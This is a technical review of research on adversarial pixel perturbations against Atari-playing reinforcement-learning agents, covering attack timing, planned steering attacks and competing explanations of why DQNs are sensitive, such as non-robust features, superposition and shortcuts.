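Lin and colleagues trained DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command, and varied the threshold to change the share of steps they perturbed. On average, perturbing about 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as perturbing all of them. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 84, where the attack's score is above the threshold, changes the agent's action from up to down, and the agent then misses the ball. A perturbation at step 25, where the attack's score is low, has no effect on the reward.

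Attacking a random quarter of the steps might have done as much damage, so the 25% figure alone isn't evidence that the score picks good moments. Kos and Song made roughly this comparison with an A3C agent in Pong. An A3C network also estimates the value of the current situation, which is the discounted reward still to come. Kos and Song added a fast-gradient perturbation only when this estimate, computed on the unperturbed frame, was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent is then close to winning a point. This did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, although the two methods perturbed similar numbers of frames per episode (about 120 and 125, respectively).

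Part of this advantage may come from perturbing consecutive frames rather than from choosing important moments. The value estimate usually changes gradually, so the frames above the threshold probably come in runs. Evenly spaced perturbations leave nine clean frames after each perturbed one, which gives the agent plenty of time to bring the paddle back. Another of their experiments fits this explanation, since computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. A fairer control would perturb runs of the same length at random points in the game. Their rule also measures something different from Lin and colleagues' rule, because the value of a situation can be high even when the choice of action makes no difference.

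In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked far fewer frames. They timed the attack by the scaled entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is 1 when all actions are equally likely and falls as one action stands out. In Pong, the entropy was low when the ball was near the paddle and close to 1 when it was far away. Their adversary had no access to the network's gradients and instead searched for pixel changes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the candidates that come closest to changing the action.

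In Breakout, changing a single pixel in about six frames per game cut a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. The average game lasted 535 frames, so the attack changed about 1% of them, or slightly more than one for each of the player's five lives. The pixel could take any grey level, so a person might well see the change, unlike the perturbations that Huang and colleagues spread over the whole image.

In Pong and Seaquest, Qu and colleagues' DQN agents kept their scores until the entropy threshold was close to 1. This apparent robustness may only reflect the scale of the Q-values. The two Pong frames above have entropies of 0.973 and 0.99997, so the attack would perturb neither frame at any threshold below 0.97. Policy-based agents assign a high probability to one action, so their entropies are much lower and the attack perturbs more frames at the same threshold.

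### Steering the agent to a chosen state

The strategically-timed attack involves no planning, but Lin and colleagues also propose an enchanting attack, which is meant to bring the agent to a particular state after a given number of steps. For example, that state could be a self-driving car's collision with a chosen obstacle.

The adversary first trains a video-prediction network to predict the frame that a list of future actions would produce from the current frame. It then samples 2,000 action sequences and ranks them by how close the predicted final frame is to the target frame. It keeps the best 400, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. It takes only the first action of the best sequence and perturbs the current frame to make the agent choose that action. The adversary plans again from each new frame, so one failed perturbation doesn't ruin the plan.

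To make sure each target was reachable, the game was saved, random actions were taken for a set number of steps, and the resulting state was recorded as the target. The saved game was then restored and the attack was run. When the target was up to about 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

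An attack succeeded if the final frame was within a fixed distance of the target frame, averaged over the image. A ball covers very few pixels, so two frames can be close by this measure and still differ in whether the agent is about to lose a point. Lin and colleagues also do not report how often an unperturbed agent would have ended up as close to the target, which matters most for targets only a few steps away. The targets were arbitrary states, and steering an agent into a specific disaster could be harder.

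The enchanting attack plans a sequence of actions with a prediction model and uses the agent's network only to find perturbations that produce those actions. It doesn't use the agent's action values to decide what would be harmful, so its success is evidence that an adversary can dictate a sequence of actions, but not that those values are informative.

### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use a prediction model, but to decide when to attack. Their critical-point attack considers every possible sequence of $N$ wrong actions from the current step. For each one, the model predicts the state $M$ steps later, and a hand-written function $T$ measures how dangerous that state is. In Pong, $T$ is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball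 is reaching the paddle's edge of the court. The adversary compares the result with what would happen without an attack:

$$\mathrm{DAM} = \big|\,T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\,\big|.$$

If this danger awareness metric is above a threshold, the adversary uses the Carlini–Wagner search to force the $N$ actions. Otherwise it waits one step and repeats the calculation.

The critical-point attack needed only two perturbed steps per life against A3C agents on Pong and Breakout, while the strategically-timed attack needed at least six in Pong and five in Breakout. Another attack trains an antagonist network, which needs no hand-written danger function. The network receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns both when to attack and which action to force, and its attack needed three steps.

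In the Atari games, the measures the two methods used to choose when to attack, the preference score and the danger metric, rose and fell together. The preference score, which comes from the agent's output for a single frame, therefore agreed with a calculation based on the positions of the ball and paddle a few steps later. This agreement is the most direct support for the idea that the agent's outputs track consequences.

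In the racing simulator TORCS, however, the danger metric and the preference score disagreed. The danger metric was high near a corner, where a steering error would send the car off the track. The preference score was high on the straight before the corner, where Sun and colleagues do not consider the steps critical. As a result, the strategically-timed attack needed about 80 steps to do what the critical-point attack did in one. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent's preference is strong on the straight because it earns more reward there.

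This failure may be less likely for a DQN, though nobody has run the TORCS comparison on one. A3C training can push the probability of the best action close to 1 even if the others are only slightly worse, so the score can be high when a mistake would lose little reward. A DQN's score comes from estimated rewards, so it should be low when the actions are worth nearly the same.

### Optimising over the whole episode

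Every attack based on the network's Q-values is limited by the fact that each Q-value estimates the return for an agent that acts well from the next step on, which an adversary who keeps perturbing the frames prevents. Suppose the agent moves the paddle the wrong way while the ball is far off. It loses nearly nothing if it can correct the mistake, but it loses a point if the adversary also blocks the correction. The score used to time the attack would be low at that first mistake, even if the mistake turned out to be important.

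Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore treat the attack as a game for the adversary to learn. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and its move is to choose the altered observation $\bar s$. Its reward is the negative of the agent's. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\chi$ is the adversary's rule for altering observations, the value to the adversary of showing the agent $\bar s$ is

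$$Q^{\chi}(s,\bar s) = -\,Q^{\pi\circ\chi}\big(s,\pi(\bar s)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the value of the action that the agent is tricked into, assuming the adversary keeps tricking it. Attacks that use the ordinary $Q^{\pi}$ leave out the later perturbations, and Russo and Proutiere call them a first-order approximation to the optimal attack. In a task where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, its average score was −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack and −163 under an attack learned in this way.

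The adversary was more restricted in Pong, where it could move only one object, the ball or either paddle, by one pixel. It had no access to the agent's weights or Q-values and learned only from the game's states and rewards. After 500 episodes of training, it reduced a DQN's score from the maximum to about −20. A player who centred the paddle on the displayed ball would still hit the real one after a one-pixel shift, so this agent's choice of action is much more sensitive to small changes in the picture than the game requires.

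In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) split the attack into two stages. They first train a separate agent, which they call the deceptive policy, to play the game as badly as possible. Then they perturb each frame so that the victim takes the action this agent would take.

They use a small grid world to explain why always preventing the victim's best action isn't the most damaging attack. The squares with rewards of 1 and −1 both lie beyond the same passage, so an adversary that always prevents the best move keeps the agent out of the passage and away from the −1 square. The best attack leaves the agent alone until it is through the passage. This may be why Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that in tasks with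 continuous actions, an attack with learned timing did more damage than one that perturbed every step.

The Atari experiments in the first of these two papers compare several attacks on the same DQNs, with the same limit on the perturbation's l2 norm in each game. Each gradient attack in the table takes ten steps.

| Average DQN score (Qiaoben and colleagues) | Q*bert | Pong | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
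|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 9,402 | 20.5 | 509 | 2,252 |
| Random noise | 7,380 | 19.9 | 217 | 976 |
| Away from the greedy action | 210 | −21.0 | 172 | 211 |
| Towards the lowest-valued action | 158 | −19.7 | 96 | 150 |
| Towards the deceptive policy's action | 14 | −21.0 | 0 | 7 |

The random-noise row provides the comparison on DQNs that the early work lacked. In Pong, noise lowered the agent's score by less than a point, while every computed perturbation of the same size made it lose nearly every point. The perturbation's direction matters in the other games too, but noise alone removed more than half the score in Space Invaders and BeamRider, so those two agents were fragile to perturbations more generally.

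Steering the agent toward the action the network values least did more damage than just pushing it off its greedy action, except in Pong. The difference is small and each average comes from only five episodes, so this is weak evidence that the network ranks the worst actions accurately. The deceptive policy, which had to learn what was harmful by playing, did more damage in three of the four games.

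### Does a high score mark a critical moment?

An attack can succeed even if the preference score is a poor guide, as long as the high-scoring frames include enough important ones. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that judging a score by the attack's success is liable to miss false negatives, the moments when the score is low but a mistake would matter a lot. An experimenter who perturbs only high-scoring frames doesn't learn what perturbing the others would have done.

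Their longer paper, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), measures how much reward an agent loses through mistakes, without perturbing the pixels. They stop the game at some step, replace the agent's next $n$ actions with random ones, and then let it play on normally. They repeat this many times from the same point and call the average loss of discounted reward the step's true criticality. They collect 1,000 such points for each agent, at both high and low scores, and compare the loss with a variant of Lin and colleagues' score. This variant is the highest Q-value minus the lowest for Ape-X, a method based on DQN, and the same difference between log probabilities for A3C.

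They describe the relationship between the score and the true loss as "noisy, weak". For the A3C agent in BeamRider, a shooting game, many of the highest-scoring moments had a true criticality of about zero. A single random action rarely mattered unless the score was above 5, but sixteen in a row did noticeable harm even at a score of 1. For the A3C agent in Pong, the loss didn't rise steadily with the score. Scores between 4 and 8 seemed to understate the importance of those situations, although the agent won almost every point.

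The score was still informative, although it missed most fatal moments. In BeamRider, the DQN-based Ape-X agent's score just before it lost its ship was among the top 5% of all its scores in 22% of cases, compared with about 5% if the score were unrelated to danger. For A3C, the figure was 47%.

These results support a limited version of the inference from timing. The difference between the unperturbed Q-values of the best and worst actions predicts losses better than chance, which it wouldn't if those values were mostly noise. The network has therefore learned something about when its actions have consequences. But the difference predicts losses only loosely, and the better attacks did better because they added knowledge of the game that the Q-values didn't provide.

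### The pixels behind a large difference

A large difference between the Q-values also doesn't show which pixels produced it. Two Pong networks can have the same outputs on every unperturbed frame even if one relies on the ball and the other on a faint pattern of grey. Their preference scores would then be the same, so an adversary using Lin and colleagues' rule would attack both at the same moments. The scores would rise as the ball neared the paddle, and a random action at that moment would do the same harm in both cases.

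This limitation is unavoidable because of how the timed attacks work. They compute the score from the clean frame, where the ball and everything that accompanies it are still in their usual relation. They then perturb the frame, so the agent acts on different values. A faint perturbation could also open a difference of 0.60 in the far frame, by the same arithmetic that closes one in the near frame, and the score would then mark a critical moment where the game has none. The score is therefore linked to the consequences in frames the game draws, but the link may fail in frames that differ from them by a few thousandths of a grey level.

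To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter would have to change the ball without the grey pattern, or the pattern without the ball.

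## Three explanations of the sensitivity

A small perturbation could flip a DQN's greedy action for several reasons. It might reverse a faint pattern that predicted reward in the training frames. It might exploit errors in the network's values for frames that training never included. Or the network might base its values on something that accompanies the cause of reward, so that its values are wrong when one appears without the other. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and may not fully apply to Q-values.

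### Patterns that are real but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for fragile patterns. It argues that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person can see it. A faint texture that predicts the label can improve accuracy just as ears and tails can, and an adversary can then fool the classifier by altering only the texture.

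They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

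$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Imagine a version of Pong in which $y = 1$ when the paddle should go up and $y = -1$ when it should go down. Each of the 28,224 inputs is on average 0.0005 lighter than usual in the first case and 0.0005 darker in the second, and also varies at random by about 0.05. A single pixel is nearly worthless, with a correlation of 0.01. The sum of all the pixels has a correlation of 0.86, and its sign gives the right answer about 95% of the time. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.001 in the wrong direction moves the sum by twice its average signal, and the correlation becomes −0.86. (Pong's real background is flat, so this only illustrates the definitions.)

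Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a general formula for linear features. If $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the typical size of $a^\top x$ over the data, then under a limit of $\epsilon$ on the perturbation

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

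Here $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change $a^\top x$. Under an l-infinity limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the imaginary Pong, the two terms are 0.86 and 1.72.

The formula also exposes a flaw in the definition. Goh mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the mixture counts as useful and non-robust. For example, a readout of the ball's height that also put a tiny weight on every background pixel would count as useful and non-robust, although the background pixels predict nothing.

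### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested for fragile patterns using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary classifier, perturbed each training image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, since a photograph of a dog might have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

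The new network scored 63.3% with a random $t$ for each image and 43.7% with a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, random relabelling gave 87.9% and fixed relabelling gave 64.4%.

The fixed rule gives better evidence, despite its lower score. With random targets, an image's original contents are unrelated to its new label, so even a weak trace of an ordinary feature can help. For example, a perturbation towards "frog" may make the picture very slightly greener. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only ten features known to be robust. After training on the random-target set, the classifier scored 23.5% on the original test set, a sizeable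 part of the 63.3%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the ImageNet result. The effect might be larger with nonlinear features.

After training on the fixed-rule set, the same features scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This is expected, since everything visible in those images points to the wrong class. A network that learned to associate a dog's ears with "cat" would misclassify ordinary dogs. Mixed features like the ball readout would fail too, because the perturbation flips only their useless part, and the network would learn to associate their useful part with the wrong label. The 43.7% is therefore strong evidence that faint patterns in the photographs predict the class, and that networks learn them even when more visible features are available.

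Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set with most of the fragile patterns removed. They took a classifier trained to resist perturbations and adjusted unrelated images until the classifier's last hidden layer responded to each one as it did to a real training image. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they built the images from an ordinary classifier instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

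### From class labels to action values

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) applies the idea to Double DQNs playing Atari games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a game's states, actions and rewards.) A changed action may not lower the score, so Korkmaz defines sensitivity by the effect on the score. A direction $v$ is sensitive if adding a small multiple of it to every observation greatly lowers the expected total reward, while adding a random vector of the same length hardly changes that reward.

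This definition doesn't require the direction to match anything useful in the frames. To check for such a match, Korkmaz looks at which actions the perturbed agent takes. If one perturbation pushes the agent towards the same action in many different frames, the network probably treats that perturbation as evidence for the action. In the game James Bond, about 35% of the changed choices went to a single action, and in Crazy Climber about 71% did. Korkmaz also found that some directions computed in one game reduce scores in others, and concludes that the games share non-robust features.

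A consistent shift is weaker evidence than it seems, as a linear example from the same paper helps to show. Let the agent choose the action with the highest score $w_a^\top s$, where $s$ is the observation and $w_a$ is the list of weights for action $a$. Adding $\eta w_b$ to the observation raises the score of action $b$ by $\eta\|w_b\|^2$ and the score of any other action $a$ by $\eta\, w_a^\top w_b$. If the weight lists are not too alike, so that $w_a^\top w_b < \alpha\|w_b\|^2$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, then $b$ gains on every rival by more than

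$$\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|w_b\|^2$$

in every frame. Once this exceeds the largest gap, the agent always picks $b$. The calculation works even if most of $w_b$ falls on pixels that are black throughout the game and so never helped to predict anything.

The relabelling experiment would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published a version for Q-values or game-playing agents. In Pong, an experimenter could perturb stored frames so that a trained DQN's greedy action switches between up and down, then train a new network to choose the switched actions. In the unaltered game, a network that had learned from the visible ball would steer away from it and lose nearly every point, so a good score would have to come from faint patterns in the frames.

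Such an experiment should train the new network on actions or on differences between Q-values. A network trained to match the Q-values themselves could achieve a low loss by learning only the large value that all the actions share, without learning which action is best.

The results would also need careful interpretation, because the new labels come from a trained network. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier briefly and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these unperturbed images scored 49.7% on the original test set. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, including its mistakes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who ran the relabelling experiment, reply in *Discussion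 and Author Responses* that this is compatible with their view, since the second network could not classify the original test images as well as it did unless the features it learned were useful.

### Errors on frames that training never included

A DQN could be sensitive even if the game's images contained no fragile patterns. It has thousands of inputs, responds to them almost linearly, and assigns similar values to different actions, so tiny errors in its response to each pixel can add up and change the action it chooses. The training loss doesn't penalise errors that appear only on perturbed frames, because it is computed on frames from the agent's own play.

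Consider a linear network with $Q(x,a) = w_a^\top x$. A training step on frame $x$ changes $w_a$ by a multiple of $x$. If a pixel is black in every frame, its input is always 0, so its weight keeps its random starting value. This has no effect on play until an adversary lightens the pixel, and thousands of such weights can add up to more than the action gap. (A convolutional network applies the same filters all over the screen, so training does change its response to an always-black corner, but only as a side effect of what it learns elsewhere.)

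Sensitivities left over from the starting weights should be specific to one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations of this kind for CIFAR-10. The method attacks a classifier $f$ while keeping ten others, trained from different starting weights, at the correct answer. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a target class $t$, it searches for a small perturbation that lowers

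$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The ten extra networks steer the search away from patterns that classifiers for this task have in common.

| Perturbations of at most 8 grey levels per pixel (Nakkiran) | Ordinary gradient attack | Attack avoiding shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
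| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on the original test after training on relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The new perturbations were almost as effective against the original network, but they didn't transfer to other networks. A new network trained on the relabelled images learned nothing from the perturbations that helped it classify ordinary photographs. It gave the shifted label for 75.9% of unaltered test images, so it had learned to connect the visible contents with the wrong labels.

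Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature depends too little on the data. For every robust feature, some non-robust feature agrees with it on all the data. For example, the ball readout with tiny background weights agrees with an ordinary readout on every natural frame. Engstrom and colleagues accept that errors can also make a network vulnerable, and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the errors wouldn't be enough, because ordinary attacks also exploit useful features.

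In a second example, the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The trained network fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. It had been robust after one pass through the data, before it learned the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues note that such networks stay robust if they are trained on correct labels and do not overfit.

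A DQN's targets always contain some of the target network's errors, and they change during training. The DQN may become fragile by fitting these errors, much as the classifier did by fitting wrong labels. This explanation is plausible, but it needs its own experiment.

The assumption of linearity has also drawn criticism. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided image classifiers into the pieces on which they are exactly linear. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, more than lines in random directions did. This refutes the strict assumption that both images lie on the same piece. It is weaker evidence against the argument that many small input changes add up to a large change in output, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes. That argument requires only a nearly linear change in output, and Carlini and Wagner's outputs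 rose almost in a straight line between the two images.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses a small grid world to show that even an agent without a neural network can fail when an adversary changes what it observes, because it acts as if its observations were always true. This is a less likely explanation for the effect of invisible perturbations in Pong, where the picture still shows the ball in the right place.

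### Many features in few dimensions

Independent errors can't easily explain why perturbations made for one network work on another. Superposition offers a way for different networks to make similar errors. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than its layer has dimensions, so that their directions have to overlap. Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The layer's activity is then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

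$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,\big(v_j^\top v_i\big).$$

The total interference from other features stays small on natural images because only a few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many of them slightly. Suppose the feature for the ball's height overlaps by 0.1 with each of sixty others. Raising each of the sixty by 0.05 changes the height reading by 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.3, although the ball hasn't moved.

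Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could control the compression. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

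In this explanation, attacks transfer between networks because features that often occur together limit how a network can arrange its directions. When the input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations made the arrangements almost the same in every network, 98% transferred. Two DQNs trained on Pong are trained on the same objects moving together, so they could plausibly develop similar overlaps without learning any faint pattern in the game's images.

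In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made small networks more vulnerable, and that training them against perturbations reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could only test the effect of robust training. They measured superposition indirectly, using the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features. The error was lower for more robust classifiers, which suggests less superposition.

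Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They suggest that a new network might learn something useful from a perturbation because the perturbation activates combinations of ordinary, useful features that interfere with one another. If so, the 43.7% result can be explained without a separate set of faint patterns in the photographs. Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

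Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Neither group tested a game-playing network, and both got their clearest results from small networks built to squeeze many features or classes into fewer dimensions. At the output end of a DQN for Pong, by contrast, hundreds of units feed three action values, so any harmful overlap would probably have to arise between the objects and movements that its hidden layers represent.

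### Cues that accompany the cause

A network can also go wrong by learning a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the cause of reward in training and that the network uses instead of the cause. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case from CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The agents learned to run to the end of the level instead. The coin and the end of the level are both plainly visible, and in training the agents could collect their reward by heading for either.

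Shortcuts are hard to avoid in Atari games because the games vary so little. If a cue accompanies the ball in every frame, the agent never sees the ball without it, however long it trains. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained on Pong rely heavily on the opponent's paddle, which tends to follow the ball.

A shortcut can explain sensitivity to an invisible attack only if the cue is faint or the network's response to a large cue is fragile. The opponent's paddle, for example, is a bright bar, and changing each pixel by 0.001 neither hides nor moves it, so reliance on the paddle does not by itself explain the sensitivity.

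Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that the non-robust features in photographs are shortcuts. These features help networks trained on labelled images but are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. Robust features are useful under both kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such patterns are real aspects of the world or artefacts. The definition of usefulness can't settle this, because it requires only a correlation with the label.

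Robustness and causality are separate properties of a feature. A feature is robust if reversing it takes a large change to the pixels, and causal if changing what the pixels depict would change what happens in the game. The table applies both distinctions to the task of moving the paddle to an approaching ball.

| | Causal: changing it in the game changes whether the paddle meets the ball | Non-causal: changing it makes no difference to that |
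|---|---|---|
| **Robust:** a tiny perturbation cannot reverse it | The ball's height, drawn as a bright block | The height of the opponent's paddle, which tends to follow the ball |
| **Non-robust:** a tiny perturbation can reverse it | The ball's height, if the game drew the ball only one grey level lighter than the background | A background that became one grey level lighter whenever the ball was high |

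The examples in the lower row are imaginary. In the upper right cell, the opponent's paddle is non-causal only for meeting this ball, since its position affects whether the opponent can return the next shot.

Non-robust features belong in the lower row, in either column, and shortcuts belong in the right-hand column, in either row. Errors on unfamiliar frames may not belong in the table, because the pixels involved need not have predicted anything during training. An agent that resists every faint perturbation could therefore still be following the opponent's paddle, and one that fails under a faint perturbation could still be following the ball.

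### What each explanation predicts

If networks learn fragile patterns from the images, networks trained separately on the same game should share sensitive directions. Ilyas and colleagues found a related effect in photographs, where the kinds of network that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original classifier. Networks trained on different games would share sensitive directions only if the same faint pattern appeared in both games and mattered to the choice of action in both. This is easier to imagine for two racing games than for Pong and a racing game.

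Networks for different games may also share approximation errors even if no common pattern predicts reward, because they often have the same layers and preprocessing and so may develop similar weak responses. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed their linear explanation partly to account for transfer between different architectures and training sets. Errors that depend on the starting weights shouldn't transfer at all. There is also little reason to expect networks for different games to share visible shortcuts, since most games have no opponent's paddle.

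Robust training penalises changes of greedy action under small perturbations. If fragile patterns are useful, the network loses information when it stops using them, so its score in the unperturbed game may fall, although Ilyas and colleagues describe cases where a classifier can be both fully accurate and fully robust. If the sensitivity comes from errors, removing them loses nothing useful, and limiting the worst error near each frame should help more than reducing the average error. If it comes from superposition, robust training should take up capacity, which a larger network could more easily spare. A robustly trained network could still rely on a large shortcut, and might rely on it more once it could no longer safely use fainter evidence.

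Korkmaz's *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) reports that robust training made agents less sensitive to some non-robust features but sensitive to a new set, which suggests that such training does not simply remove fragile patterns.

The explanations lead to the most clearly different predictions when an experimenter changes the game. An agent that relies on a shortcut should fail when the cue no longer accompanies the cause, even if every object looks normal, and robust training shouldn't prevent this if the cue is large. An agent that relies on faint patterns should be vulnerable to small changes in colour or contrast that a person would ignore. If the sensitivity comes from errors on unfamiliar frames, many kinds of change could do some harm, but a change not computed from the network's gradients should act more like random noise, with most of its small effects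 cancelling out. Such errors would therefore be a poor explanation for a large loss of score that appeared only when one particular object moved differently.

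## Whether sensitive directions are shared across states and games

If a DQN's sensitivity comes from patterns in the game's images, a perturbation computed for one frame should also work on other frames, and on other networks that learned from similar images. In 2022 Korkmaz tested this on Double DQNs trained on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one frame and added it, unchanged, to every frame of a new episode, to the frames of a different game, and to the input of robustly trained networks. Scores often collapsed, and Korkmaz concluded that the games contain shared non-robust features. But the collapse could have other causes, because networks for different games also share things besides patterns in their images.

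### A definition based on lost reward

Korkmaz defines a sensitive direction by lost reward, not by changed actions. In terms of the total discounted reward $R$, a direction $v$ must satisfy, for some small $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t+\epsilon v] \ll \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t+\epsilon r] \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t].$$

The agent chooses every action from the observation after the bar, and $r$ is a random direction of the same length as $v$.

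In Korkmaz's linear example, a large enough step along the weight list $w_b$ makes the agent pick action $b$ in every frame. The full proposition adds that a random step of the same length does almost nothing if the agent has many inputs. Besides the limit $\alpha$ on the overlap between weight lists, it assumes that no list is more than $\beta$ times as long as another. It also assumes a set of frames that supplies much of the reward, in which the best action leads every rival by between $c$ and $d$. Some action $b$ earns nothing in many of these frames. Then $w_b$ is a sensitive direction. A step of

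$$\epsilon = \frac{2d}{(1-\alpha)\,\|w_b\|^2}$$

along $w_b$ raises $b$ by more than $2d$ relative to every rival, which overturns any lead. After a random step of the same length, the best action of an agent with $n$ inputs still leads by more than

$$c - \frac{4\,t\,d\,\beta^3}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n}},$$

except with a probability that falls very quickly as $t$ grows. With many inputs, the subtracted term is small.

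With 28,224 inputs, weight lists with an l2 norm of 1, $\alpha = 0.1$ and leads between 0.01 and 0.05, the step has an l2 norm of 0.11, or about 0.0007 per pixel. Along $w_b$, it moves the value of $b$ by at least 0.1 relative to every rival. A step of the same size in a random direction typically changes the difference between two actions' values by about 0.001, a tenth of the smallest lead.

A linear agent uses the same weights in every frame, so it is sensitive to the same perturbation directions in all of them. A DQN's gradients change from frame to frame, so experiments are needed to measure how much its sensitive directions are shared across frames.

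### One direction for a whole episode

Korkmaz picked a random frame $s$ from one episode and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the greedy action there. The experiment kept only the direction of this perturbation, $v(s)$, and added it to every frame $s'_i$ of a separate episode:

$$s_i^* = s'_i + \kappa\,\frac{v(s)}{\|v(s)\|_2}.$$

The length $\kappa$ is small enough that Gaussian noise of the same l2 norm has little effect on the score. For comparison, Korkmaz ran the usual attack, which computes a new direction for every frame.

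One version of the experiment used the Carlini–Wagner search. Another used an elastic-net search, which adds a penalty on the l1 norm and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_2\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_1 + c\,J(s+\delta).$$

Here $J$ is the attack loss, and the added penalty favours larger changes to fewer pixels.

Games score on very different scales, so Korkmaz reports the impact of each perturbation,

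$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}.$$

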